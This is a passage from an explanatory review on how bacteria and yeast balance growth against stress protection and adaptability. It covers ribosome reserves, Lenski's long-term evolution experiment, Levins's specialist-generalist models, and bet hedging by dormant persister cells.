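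Their experiments support the first half of the argument. When they moved cells from ten poorer media into rich broth, the initial jump in growth agreed reasonably well with the prediction from the cells' ribosome content, without any fitted parameters. The match with mealtimes is much weaker evidence. For a starving cell, the normal reserve gives roughly 90% or more of the best possible growth for any feast up to about three and a half hours, so selection in the gut could have favoured a range of reserves. The experiments also varied only the food before the switch, not the reserve itself. Mori and colleagues suggest changing the number of ribosomal RNA genes to vary the reserve.

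Cells keep other proteins in reserve besides ribosomes. *Quantification and Classification of E. coli Proteome Utilization and Unused Protein Costs* divides the protein that does not serve current growth into two groups, one that prepares the cell for other nutrients and one that helps it resist stress. Both make up a smaller share of the cell's protein as growth speeds up. Spare ribosomes help most when the new food supplies ready-made building blocks. A cell that moves from rich broth to a simple sugar needs enzymes to make its own amino acids, so a reserve for one kind of change may be useless for another.

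### Faster growth from a single mutation

If these reserves slow growth, selection in constant conditions should remove them. Utrilla, O'Brien and colleagues (2016), in *Global Rebalancing of Cellular Resources by Pleiotropic Point Mutations*, studied two mutations that arose in *E. coli* evolving on glucose, each of which changes a single amino acid in RNA polymerase. Introducing either mutation into the ancestral strain made it grow about 25% faster, because the cells took up glucose about 14% faster and turned each gram of it into about 11% more cell material.

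The mutants did worse than normal cells at nearly everything that involved change. They swam less, took longer to switch between foods, and fewer survived acid shock or an antibiotic. They also grew more slowly in rich broth. This is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation helps in one environment and harms in another. However, the mutants grew faster than normal cells in mildly acidic medium, even though fewer survived sudden strong acid.

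Expression of 243 genes changed in the same way in both mutants. Expression mostly rose in genes for growth and fell in genes for stress resistance and swimming. Fast growth alone could produce this pattern, so Utrilla and colleagues also compared normal and mutant cells in chemostats that held them at the same growth rate. The protective genes were still less active in the mutants, but the growth genes no longer differed. The mutations therefore reduce expression of the protective genes directly, while expression of the growth genes rises because the cells grow faster.

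A third polymerase mutation, selected on glycerol, changed expression in much the same way. This somewhat supports the idea that normal cells grow slowly on glycerol because they reserve resources for other conditions, although expression is only indirect evidence of how well cells cope with change.

Such mutations turn up repeatedly. In *Convergent genetic adaptation of Escherichia coli in minimal media*, Venkataraman, Nagendra and colleagues (2024) let six populations evolve on glucose and six on galactose for 300 generations, and traced side effects in other environments to new mutations in the same enzyme. Not all the side effects were harmful, since some of the mutations made the bacteria resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin, which none of the populations had encountered.

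### Present yield against ease of adjustment

A cell could also make change easier by never adjusting its metabolism too closely to present conditions. In 2012 Schuetz and colleagues tested this with metabolic fluxes, the rates at which material passes through each reaction. According to the 2025 review *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, they considered three competing goals: making as much ATP as possible, making as much cell material as possible, and keeping the total flux small, which saves enzyme. With three goals, the Pareto-optimal sets of fluxes form a surface, much as the best heat-shock designs formed a curve for two costs.

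The measured fluxes lay close to the surface but noticeably off it. Schuetz and colleagues concluded that cells give up some performance in each condition so that they can adjust their fluxes less when conditions change, such as when oxygen runs out.

A simple example shows why this could help. Suppose a cell does best by sending 80% of its carbon down one pathway when oxygen is present and 20% when it is absent. If the cell settles for 75% and 25%, it has to shift only 50 percentage points instead of 60 each time oxygen appears or disappears. As with the *lac* proteins, a small departure from the optimum loses very little, and here it also reduces the adjustment needed. A cell that sits exactly at each optimum would therefore be adjusting too much, unless conditions change very rarely or adjusting has no drawback.

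The measurements alone do not establish this explanation, because the fluxes could also lie away from the surface if selection also favored a fourth objective, such as stress resistance, or if selection on the fluxes were weak. The explanation would be convincing if the real fluxes needed less rearrangement than other sets of fluxes equally far from the surface.

### When growth and resistance improve together

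Growth and protection can conflict for two reasons. The cell may lack the protein or energy to improve both, which is a physical trade-off. Or it may be able to improve both, but a single switch turns one up whenever it turns the other down, which is a regulatory trade-off. A mutation can remove a regulatory trade-off, but under a physical one it can only improve one by worsening the other.

Utrilla and colleagues regard the conflict in their mutants as physical. In their whole-cell model, the resources the mutants saved on protection were enough to account for their faster growth. The review *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* describes similar evidence from yeast. Variants that keep the genes for using galactose slightly active in glucose switch to galactose with little or no lag, but grow more slowly on glucose because they make extra protein.

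A limited budget explains the effects of RpoS less well. It can explain why cells with more RpoS grow more slowly, but it less readily explains why there are more than a dozen particular foods that they can barely use. That looks like a consequence of how the genes are regulated. *Polymorphism and selection of rpoS in pathogenic Escherichia coli* selected mutants of a disease-causing strain that grew better on succinate, one of these foods. Most had lost RpoS, but 5 of the 30 examined had an intact *rpoS* and grew better because of some other mutation.

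The clearest challenge comes from RNA polymerase. Choudhury, Gachet and colleagues (2023), in *Deep mutational scanning reveals the molecular determinants of RNA polymerase-mediated adaptation*, made about 6,000 variants of a region of the enzyme that includes one of Utrilla's two mutations, and measured how well each grew in five media. Variants that did well in one medium tended to do well in all five. The group rebuilt and tested some of these, which grew faster but took longer to switch from glucose to acetate, so the trade-off between growth and lag appeared again.

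Choudhury and colleagues then searched the same region for mutations with the opposite effect. When *E. coli* starves, it makes ppGpp, a signal molecule that shifts RNA polymerase from growth genes to maintenance genes, including those for making amino acids. Cells that lack ppGpp need added amino acids to grow, so the researchers selected polymerase mutants that could grow without them. These mutations clustered near the DNA, while those that sped up growth clustered near another part of the enzyme. Combining the two kinds of mutation improved both growth and maintenance.

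This result shows that not every gain in growth over the normal enzyme has to come at the expense of maintenance. There can still be a physical limit, because protein and energy are finite, and a cell that has not yet made the best use of them can improve in both ways at once. The selection without ppGpp also tests a narrower ability than surviving acid or months of starvation. To look for the limit, one could let the combined mutant evolve further on glucose, then measure its lag and its survival under several stresses. If each new gain in growth again came with a loss of protection, the cells would probably have reached the physical limit.

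## Specialists and generalists in constant and changing environments

Even when growth and protection truly conflict, selection may favour a cell that excels at one and fails at the other over one that compromises. The ecologist Richard Levins showed in the 1960s that the outcome depends on the shape of the trade-off and on whether an organism's fitness in good and bad periods adds up or multiplies.

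### The shape of the trade-off

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, plotted each possible type of organism as a point on a graph, with its fitness in condition 1 on one axis and in condition 2 on the other. The outer edge of these points is the trade-off curve. If the two conditions differ little compared with what an individual can tolerate, the curve bulges outwards, and an intermediate type does fairly well in both. If they differ a lot, the curve bends inwards, and an intermediate type does badly in both. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, call the first case a weak trade-off and the second a strong one.

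A straight line is the borderline case. Say a type has fitness x in condition 1 and 1 − x in condition 2, and condition 1 occurs 70% of the time. If every individual meets both conditions many times in its life, its overall fitness is the arithmetic mean,

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x,

which is highest at x = 1. The best type is a pure specialist in the commoner condition, with no ability at all in the other.

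Now suppose that the whole population spends each generation in one condition or the other. Long-term growth then depends on the geometric mean, x^0.7 · (1 − x)^0.3. It peaks where 0.7/x = 0.3/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.7. The pure specialist has a geometric mean of zero, because the first generation in condition 2 leaves no survivors.

Bending the line changes both answers. Here w₁ and w₂ are a type's fitness in the two conditions, and condition 1 still occurs 70% of the time:

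| Trade-off | Best w₁ and w₂ by arithmetic mean | Best w₁ and w₂ by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: w₁² + w₂² = 1 | 0.92 and 0.39 | 0.84 and 0.55 |
| Straight line: w₁ + w₂ = 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| Strong: √w₁ + √w₂ = 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.49 and 0.09 |

With the strong trade-off, the best single type has a geometric mean of only 0.29. A lineage that produced 70% specialists for condition 1 and 30% for condition 2 would reach 0.54. This advantage is the basic argument for random diversification.

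Levins applied the geometric mean whenever an individual spends its whole life in one condition. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues rightly restrict it to changes that affect the whole population at once, because a lineage's successes and failures within one generation add rather than multiply.

For microbes, x and 1 − x may be growth rates rather than the factors by which the population multiplies. The long-run growth rate is then 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), however slowly the conditions alternate. The specialist wins again, because it stops growing in condition 2 instead of dying. A generalist microbe therefore does better only if the curve of growth rates bulges outwards or if the bad condition kills.

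Levins reached similar conclusions with two other models, one of which included simple genetics, and took the agreement as a sign that the result did not depend on any one simplification. But all three models assume that a type's fitness in a given condition does not depend on which other types are present. Levins claimed only that populations should differ in the same direction as their optima, not that evolution would reach those optima.

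### What 50,000 generations on glucose removed

A population that always lives in one condition gains nothing from doing well in another, so we expect it to specialise. The best-known test is the long-term evolution experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*. Each day, researchers transfer a sample of each population to fresh medium in which glucose is practically the only food. By 20,000 generations, the populations' fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%.

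Such a population can lose other abilities through antagonistic pleiotropy, as Utrilla's fast-growing mutants did. It can also lose them through mutation accumulation, in which genes that glucose-fed cells do not need pick up defects that do no harm on glucose, and some of these spread by chance. The two processes should leave different traces:

| Evidence | Antagonistic pleiotropy | Mutation accumulation |
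|---|---|---|
| Timing of losses | Mostly early, when adaptation is fastest | Spread evenly over time |
| Functions lost | Often the same ones in separate populations | Different ones in each population |
| Effect of a high mutation rate | Little | Many more losses |
| Effect of the mutation alone, in the ancestor, on glucose | Faster growth | None |

Only the last test is decisive. A harmless defect can spread early if it is in the same cell as a beneficial mutation, and separate populations may lose different functions because selection favoured different mutations in each.

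In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) applied the first three tests. He and Lenski also published this work as a paper that year. He put cells on plates with 95 carbon sources and a dye that responds to respiration, and 64 of the sources gave usable readings. After 2,000 generations, use of 9 of the 64 had declined consistently across the populations. The number rose to 16 by 10,000 generations and stayed there. Three populations had acquired defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about 100-fold, but their diets were not significantly narrower than those of the others. Cooper concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy was the main cause.

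The decisive test involved ribose, a sugar that all 12 populations had lost the ability to use within 2,000 generations. Mutants with only this defect grew slightly better on glucose. But the mutation also arose unusually often, because a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes often deleted them. A high mutation rate therefore explains much of the regularity of even the clearest case of antagonistic pleiotropy.

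Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a serious problem with the dye. It showed a decline even on glucose, where the populations had plainly improved. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, cells respired without growing at all. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth rates in shaken cultures, in nearly the same medium as the original experiment. Counting each combination of strain and food as one case, they found the following changes from the ancestor:

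| Generation | Mutation rate | Faster growth | Slower growth | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | High | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | High | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 50,000 generations on one sugar, bacteria with a normal mutation rate had improved on other foods more often than they had got worse, even though Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the dye had indicated losses. The populations with a high mutation rate did become specialists, but this was not obvious until 50,000 generations.

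A test at a lower temperature suggests that the mutations reduced growth by making proteins less stable. Random changes to a protein often have this effect, and cooling can partly make up for it. Relative to the ancestor, strains with a high mutation rate did better at 30 °C than at their usual 37 °C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases. They also regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had lost it completely. Strains with a normal mutation rate did better in 56 cases and worse in 57. The high-rate strains showed no such pattern at 20,000 generations either, so the repair defect itself was not responsible.

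In the commentary *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) accepted that growth rate is the better measure and that mutation accumulation had turned the populations with faulty DNA repair into specialists. He still attributed the early losses to selection, and the arithmetic supports him. Harmless mutations spread through a population at the rate at which they arise in a single cell, here about one per 1,000 generations. That gives about two in the first 2,000 generations and 50 in 50,000, in a genome of more than 4,000 genes. "Primarily through mutation accumulation" therefore describes the populations with a high mutation rate well, but mutation accumulation can hardly explain most of the 52 declines in the others.

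Some of those declines may reflect a lack of citrate rather than a lost ability to use the foods tested. The original medium contains citrate, which most of the populations cannot eat, but Leiby and Marx left it out of their main measurements. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* reports that several populations came to need citrate to take up iron for their best growth on glucose. Testing growth on different foods would not identify this narrow tuning. When Leiby and Marx put the citrate back, some of the declines shrank, but the difference between populations with high and normal mutation rates remained.

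Changes in heat and cold tolerance give more support to antagonistic pleiotropy. Cooper's thesis reports that after 20,000 generations at 37 °C, the populations grew faster than their ancestor at moderate temperatures and more slowly at extreme ones, with most of the change in the first 2,000 generations. But adaptation to one temperature does not always harm performance at another. In earlier experiments reviewed in the thesis, bacteria adapted to low temperature often did worse in the heat, but those adapted to high temperature seldom did worse in the cold.

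Most unused abilities apparently burdened the cells too little for selection to remove them. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* supports this, although the mutations that matter here are the few that selection favours, and those may differ from new mutations in general. Some other abilities were still in use. The cells release acetate while they eat glucose, and growth on acetate improved more consistently than growth on any other alternative food.

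### When conditions alternate

Even a daily transfer to the same medium produces a changing environment. Lenski's bacteria use up their glucose within a few hours and go without it for the rest of the day. In yeast, the time between transfers can affect which food matters. According to *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments* (2026), the cells finish fermenting the glucose after about 20 hours and then switch to respiration. They spend about 4 hours respiring if transferred every 24 hours, and about 28 if transferred every 48. The study compares mutants that evolved under each schedule and treats the schedules as two different environments.

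Experiments of this kind rely on barcodes, short DNA tags that let researchers follow hundreds of thousands of lineages in one flask. *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* (2021) used them to study deliberately alternating environments. Yeast evolved for 192 generations under eight schedules involving the antifungal drug fluconazole and a poor food, a mixture of glycerol and ethanol. The researchers isolated 336 clones from each experiment and remeasured 1,578 distinct clones in five environments. These included the drug alone, the poor food alone, and two alternating schedules, one with 8 generations in the drug and 24 on the poor food, and the other with 8 in each.

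Measuring the clones under alternation as well as in each condition separately is a useful precaution, because a clone might do well in the drug and on the poor food but switch slowly between them, like the bacteria that stall between glucose and acetate. Another clone might succeed under alternation only because it switches quickly. The study concludes that the pattern of change influenced how the yeast adapted, so the time a population spends in each condition is not enough to predict what evolves.

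A generalist need not be mediocre. *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations reveals common, strong, and variable pleiotropic* (2023) let yeast adapt to 12 constant conditions and found that the resulting mutations often had strong but variable effects in other conditions. *Distinguishing mutants that resist drugs via different mechanisms* (2024) ran 12 evolution experiments with different doses and combinations of fluconazole and a second drug, radicicol, each starting from about 300,000 lineages. Some earlier work had suggested that mutants resistant to fluconazole are sensitive to radicicol. The 2024 study instead sorts mutants by the trade-offs they face, on the principle that cells that resist a drug by different mechanisms do badly in different environments. Levins drew one curve for each pair of conditions, but each kind of mutation can have its own. A population may follow a strong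 trade-off only because the first successful mutation happened to impose one.

Alternation may also fail to produce a generalist because the population splits. *Complex Ecotype Dynamics Evolve in Response to Fluctuating Resources* (2022) grew *E. coli* in ten-day cycles of feast and famine. The populations quickly split into coexisting types, and in the most closely studied population, each type may live partly on substances that the other releases. Two types have similarly coexisted in one of Lenski's populations for over 40,000 generations. One grows fast on glucose but tends to burst when the food runs out, and the other grows more slowly on glucose and feeds on the remains of burst cells. Levins's assumption does not hold here, because the success of each type depends on how common the other is.

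### Selecting for movement and growth together

In the long-term experiment, selection acted mainly on growth. Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues (2017), in *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, selected on two conflicting traits, swimming speed and growth rate. They placed *E. coli* at the centre of a plate of soft agar, where the cells ate the nearby food and swam outwards. After a fixed time, they took cells from the outer edge and used them to start a new plate. A colony spreads faster if its cells swim faster or multiply faster.

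| | Rich medium | Minimal medium (galactose) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 15 rounds of 12 hours | 10 rounds of 48 hours |
| Generations per round | 10 to 12 | Fewer than 10 |
| Speed of spread | Up nearly 50% in five rounds | About tripled in ten rounds |
| Swimming | Faster | Slower |
| Growth | Slower | Faster |

Selection for the same outcome therefore led to opposite changes. Fraebel and colleagues explain this with a model in which the trait with more heritable variation in a given environment improves at the other's expense. Their control experiments fit this model. About 200 generations of plain growth in rich liquid medium made the bacteria spread only 3.5% faster, whereas about 120 generations in minimal medium made them spread twice as fast. Growth had little room to improve in rich medium, where the cells already grew about ten times as fast as in minimal medium. The group also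 put individual mutations into the bacteria and confirmed that these mutations improved one trait and worsened the other, the direct test that Leiby and Marx recommended for the glucose populations.

In *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off* (2016), Yi and Dean alternated *E. coli* between a phase of growth and a phase of selection for chemotaxis. During the first two weeks, chemotaxis improved greatly and growth rates hardly changed, so there was no trade-off yet. Selection for growth was stronger, but chemotaxis improved first because mutations with a large effect on it were available. Later the population reached the trade-off, and a mutation in FliA, a protein that regulates the swimming genes, eased it. The mutant cells swam less while they were multiplying fast and more as the food ran out.

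Regulation could help here because the cells needed growth and movement at different times. At the edge of Fraebel's colonies, cells needed both at once, so switching between them could not resolve the conflict. Even where regulation would help, it may not evolve quickly. The *lac* populations that Poelwijk's group exposed to alternating demands only shifted their expression up or down.

Swimming is a burden when selection does not favor movement. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* notes that *E. coli* builds more flagella on poor foods, presumably to look for better ones, and that in laboratory flasks mutants benefit most from lacking flagella on those same foods. The review also describes fast growers and fast swimmers that coexist on one patch because each type, when rare, can outcompete the other.

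### How often conditions change

Whether regulation is worth having depends on how fast a cell can respond and how long each condition lasts. Take a cell that grows at 1.0 per hour with the right proteins for the present condition and at 0.2 with the wrong ones. An unregulated generalist grows at 0.7 in both. A regulated cell needs three hours to change its proteins, during which it grows at 0.2, and the regulatory machinery then holds it to 0.98. If both conditions last equally long, the average growth rates are:

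| Hours in each condition | Specialist | Unregulated generalist | Regulated cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 8.4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 240 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

When conditions change faster than the cell can respond, regulation does harm, because the cell keeps making proteins suited to the condition that has just ended. The changes average out, so the best fixed set of proteins does better than regulation. That set need not be the generalist's compromise, since if the generalist grew at only 0.5, the trade-off would be strong and the specialist would do better. Once each condition lasts several times as long as the response takes, regulation does better than either fixed strategy.

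At the other extreme, the second condition may be too rare to matter. If each visit to it lasts 12 hours, the regulated cell gains about 4.7 on the specialist in the logarithm of population size per visit, even after two slow changeovers. But it loses 0.02 for every hour in the first condition, so the specialist wins if the visits are more than about 234 hours, or about 340 generations, apart. If the second condition kills the specialist, each tenfold reduction in its numbers during a visit lengthens the break-even interval by another 115 hours.

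If the regulation slows growth too little for selection to act on, only mutation removes it. Poelwijk's group estimated that the *lac* repressor would take about a million generations to disappear in this way. With a mutation rate 100 times as high, it would take about 10,000 generations, which is roughly how long Lenski's populations with faulty DNA repair took to become specialists.

Losing an ability can also prevent later adaptation. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (2025) compared normal *E. coli* with a strain that lacked fimbriae, hair-like fibres that help the cells colonise surfaces. In flasks with surfaces to settle on, the strain without fimbriae did better at first because it didn't use energy to form a weak surface film, as normal cells did. Normal cells then evolved stronger films and spread into new space, which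 the other strain could not do. In well-mixed flasks, where films give no advantage, the two strains evolved similarly.

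## Random switching against sensing: when diversity pays

Regulation helps a cell only if the cell detects a change and responds in time. A lineage can also protect itself without detecting anything through diversifying bet hedging among genetically identical cells. Bacterial persistence is the best-known example. An antibiotic kills most cells in an *E. coli* population, but a few survive because they are dormant and many antibiotics kill only growing cells. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, point out that some cells are dormant before the drug arrives, and that most do not become dormant when it does. Once the survivors resume growth, roughly the same small fraction of their descendants is dormant, so the survivors are not resistant mutants.

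### How many cells should stay dormant

A small model shows when such a mixture is worth having. A period is good with probability p and bad otherwise, and all the cells meet the same one. In a good period a growing cell multiplies by F, and in a bad one it dies. A dormant cell simply persists. If a fraction x of the cells grow in each period, the population multiplies by 1 + (F − 1)x in good periods and by 1 − x in bad ones. Its long-run growth rate is the logarithm of its geometric-mean fitness:

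Λ = p ln(1 + (F − 1)x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

At the best x, a few more growing cells would gain as much in good periods as they lose in bad ones:

p(F − 1)/(1 + (F − 1)x) = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which gives x = (pF − 1)/(F − 1).

If good periods occur with probability p = 0.7 and growing cells multiply fourfold in them (F = 4), the optimal fraction of cells to have growing is x = 0.6. The population then grows 2.8-fold in good periods and shrinks to 40% in bad ones, so its long-run growth rate, in natural-log units, is 0.45 per period. If every cell grew, the expected population size would also rise 2.8-fold per period, but the first bad period would kill the whole lineage.

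If pF is 1 or less, the formula gives no growing cells, because good periods are too rare, or allow too little growth, to justify the risk. Lacoste and colleagues work through the case F = 2, in which the best dormant fraction is twice the probability of meeting the antibiotic. If the antibiotic appears in 10% of periods, for example, the best dormant fraction is 20%.

### What a sensor is worth

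With a perfect sensor, every cell grows in good periods and sleeps in bad ones, so the long-run growth rate is p ln F. The value of the information is this rate minus the best rate without a sensor. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty that the sensor removes, measured by the Shannon entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Probability of a good period | Best growing fraction (F = 4) | Growth without a sensor | Growth with a perfect sensor | Value of the sensor | Uncertainty (nats) |
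|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

At p = 0.7, the sensor is worth having as long as maintaining it reduces growth by less than 0.52 per period. At p = 0.99, even a perfect sensor adds only 0.05, because a few dormant cells are enough to protect the population from an occasional bad period.

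The value is always below the uncertainty here. When some cells grow and others are dormant, the gap is (1 − p) ln(F/(F − 1)), or 0.09 at p = 0.7. The gap exists because a cell that is dormant in a good period misses a chance to grow but survives. *The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2018) shows that the gap disappears when every mismatch is fatal. The model is then the same as a horse race that the physicist John Kelly analysed in 1956, in which a gambler loses every bet except the one on the winner. The gambler's capital grows fastest if he bets on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, and a reliable tip is worth exactly the entropy of the race.

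Whatever the growth factors, a perfect sensor can raise a lineage's growth rate by at most the entropy of the conditions. A lineage without a sensor can assign cells to phenotypes in the proportions in which the conditions occur, here 70% growing and 30% dormant. At least 70% of its cells then have the right phenotype in good periods, and at least 30% do in bad periods, so it multiplies by at least 0.7 or 0.3 times the factor of a lineage with a perfect sensor. Its growth rate is therefore lower by at most the entropy, −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61.

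For an imperfect cue, the bound is the mutual information, the average amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time in both conditions and all cells receive the same reading. This cue carries 0.32 nats. When it indicates a bad period, all cells should stay dormant. When it indicates a good one, 94% should grow and the rest should stay dormant, because a single false reading would wipe out the lineage if every cell grew. The cue raises growth from 0.45 to 0.76, a gain of 0.31. Removing the remaining 0.29 nats of uncertainty would add only 0.21.

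The mutual-information bound applies only if all the cells receive the same cue. Bacteria sense their surroundings separately, and if their errors are independent, 90% of them are right in every period. Even if each cell follows its own reading, the population multiplies by 3.7 in good periods and 0.9 in bad ones, which gives a growth rate of 0.88. The sensor adds 0.44 to the growth rate, more than the 0.32 nats that each reading carries. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, show that the average fitness gain from individually sensed signals is always greater than their mutual information. They attribute this to selection of the cells that happened to receive a better signal. Independent errors thus provide some diversification even when every cell follows its own reading.

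### Matching the switching rate to the environment

In the dormancy model, each cell's state is redrawn at random every period. But real conditions often last for many generations, and cells tend to inherit their parent's state, so the switching rate becomes the important quantity. In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared random switching with sensing in a model that includes both features.

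Say that a condition lasts for an average time τ, and that cells leave the phenotype that suits it at a rate s. During each stay, the lineage loses about sτ from the logarithm of its size, because cells keep switching to a phenotype that grows more slowly. Kussell and Leibler call this the diversity cost. When conditions change, the cells that switched early have to take over the population. The fewer of them there are, the longer this takes, and each halving of s adds ln 2 to the loss. The total loss, sτ − ln s plus a constant, is smallest at

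s = 1/τ.

Cells should therefore switch about as often as the environment does. If several conditions can follow the present one, each phenotype's share of the switching should equal the probability that the condition it suits comes next. For example, if a condition lasts 100 hours on average and two others are equally likely to follow, the best switching rate is 0.005 per hour to each of the two corresponding phenotypes.

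A sensing cell avoids the diversity cost but has to maintain its sensor. Let c be the amount by which the sensor slows growth, Δ the growth advantage of the right phenotype over the wrong one, and m the rate at which sensing cells switch after a change. If all conditions last equally long, sensing wins when

c < [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/m) + I]/τ.

The 1 is the growth lost to diversity at the best switching rate, and the first logarithm reflects how long the few early switchers need to take over the population. The second logarithm is the sensing cells' own delay. I is the entropy of the next condition, and it is zero if two conditions alternate.

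With Δ and m both 1 per hour and two alternating conditions that each last 100 hours, sensing outperforms random switching only if the sensor slows growth by less than 0.042 per hour. This limit falls to 0.0065 when conditions last 1,000 hours and to 0.0009 at 10,000. If any of four conditions could follow with equal probability, the limit at 100 hours would rise to 0.056. Sensing is therefore more valuable when conditions are less predictable and change more often.

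Kussell and Leibler suggested that this could explain why *E. coli* senses lactose, which appears at least every few tens of generations, but seems to become dormant at random. Antibiotics may be rare in its natural habitats. The suggestion is plausible, but they acknowledged that direct evidence was scarce. Their formulas also assume that each condition lasts long enough for the population to settle. When conditions change very rapidly, never switching can be better.

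If conditions persist for very long, genetic mutation can replace random switching. In a model by Lacoste and colleagues, offspring can vary through heritable mutations or through non-heritable chance differences in development. Developmental variation is best when the environment varies strongly but is weakly correlated from one generation to the next. Inherited variation does better when the correlation is high, because a parent's survival is then good evidence about the conditions its offspring will face.

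### Sensors with different faults

The burden of running a sensor is only one reason to switch at random. Wolf, Vazirani and Arkin (2005), in *Diversity in times of adversity*, used game theory to study what cells should do when their sensors are faulty. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare mutant strategy can displace.

In Wolf and colleagues' main example, two conditions alternate every ten generations. Cells in the right state for a condition grow at 0.3 per generation, and cells in the wrong state decline at 0.4. A population that stays in either state eventually dies out, but one that switches at random at a rate of 0.1 per generation grows. At a rate of 0.01, the population still dies out because too few cells are ready for each change, and at 0.6 it grows more slowly because too many cells are in the wrong state. When each condition lasts 1,000 generations,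 the best rate is about 0.001. These results agree with Kussell and Leibler's rule, although Wolf and colleagues found them by numerical search.

They had expected that any serious sensor fault would favour random switching, but the answer depended on the fault:

| Sensor | Best strategy | Example from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses most changes, or responds very late | Switch at random all the time | Best if cells notice fewer than about 20% of changes |
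| Notices changes but often misidentifies the new condition | Diversify only when a change occurs | With 60% accuracy, all cells obey a reading of the common condition, but only 60% obey a reading of the rare one |
| Fairly accurate but noisy | Obey the sensor slowly | A response rate of 0.3 per generation does better than 1.5 |
| Accurate | Obey the sensor at once | Faster responses are always better |

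The slow response in the third row filters out brief false readings, as smoothing does in bacterial chemotaxis. Wolf and colleagues also asked how a cell should divide a fixed budget between noticing changes and identifying conditions. They found that the whole budget should go towards noticing changes when there is no noise, and most of it when there is. This result may depend on their model having only two conditions, since a cell with twenty possible conditions would gain much more from identifying the right one.

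Random switching also loses its advantage if cells meet the conditions at different times. When Wolf and colleagues let individual cells move between two constant habitats, the fastest-growing population was a fixed mixture of two types that never switched. Each habitat already maintained a supply of the type suited to it, so switching only turned well-suited cells into badly suited ones.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

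The strategy with the highest long-run growth can be dangerous in the short run. In the dormancy model with p = 0.7 and F = 4, the logarithm of population size grows by an average of 0.45 per period, but its standard deviation is 0.89 after one period and grows with the square root of time. For about the first four periods, the standard deviation is larger than the average total growth.

A small departure from the optimum reduces this risk with little loss of growth. If 50% of the cells grow instead of 60%, long-run growth falls by 3%, while the fluctuations shrink by 17%. If 30% grow, the fluctuations are about half as large, but growth is 23% lower. Lacoste and colleagues note that investors reduce risk in the same way, by staking only part of what Kelly's rule recommends. A small population could therefore benefit from having more dormant cells than the number that maximizes long-run growth.

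Wolf and colleagues found a similar conflict in an environment that spent about 50 generations in one condition for every five or so in the other. Cells that always stayed in the state suited to the common condition had a long-run growth rate of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for random switchers. But of 200 simulated populations that started with four cells each, four that never switched died out, and no switching population did. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but growth also varied less with switching (a variance of 0.034, compared with 0.105 without it), which suggests that switching was safer.

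*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) criticises models of this kind for assuming an infinite time horizon. The criticism matters most for small populations and rare disasters. For a large population that meets good and bad periods every few days, the long-run growth rate soon predicts which strategy wins.

### Persisters and engineered switchers

Persistence broadly fits these models. In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues reported that *E. coli* cells switch spontaneously and reversibly between normal growth and a slower-growing state in which antibiotics kill fewer of them. The experiments showed no sign that cells sensed the drug. But Lacoste and colleagues note that persisters are more common when nutrients are poor, so the switching depends on the environment and seems to combine sensing with chance.

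The number of persisters is poor evidence about how often their ancestors met antibiotics. In the model with F = 2, a dormant fraction of one in 10,000 would be ideal if the drug appeared once in 20,000 periods. A strain with twice as many dormant cells would grow only about 0.0015% more slowly per period in the same environment. Selection between these strains would be extremely weak, so a wide range of drug frequencies could have produced the fraction we see.

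The theory is easier to test by changing the switching rate. In yeast, the gene network for using galactose has two stable states, and cells switch between them at random. *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment* describes how experimenters used this property to tune the switching probabilities. In 2008, Murat Acar and colleagues engineered fast and slow switchers this way. The theory predicts that fast switchers will outcompete slow ones where conditions change often, and the reverse where they change rarely. Experiments with engineered strains can test whether matching the switching rate to the environment raises growth, but they cannot show that natural strains have evolved such a match. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) noted that nobody had yet tested whether real bacteria reach the growth advantage that the information bound allows.

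### Lag times that match the drug

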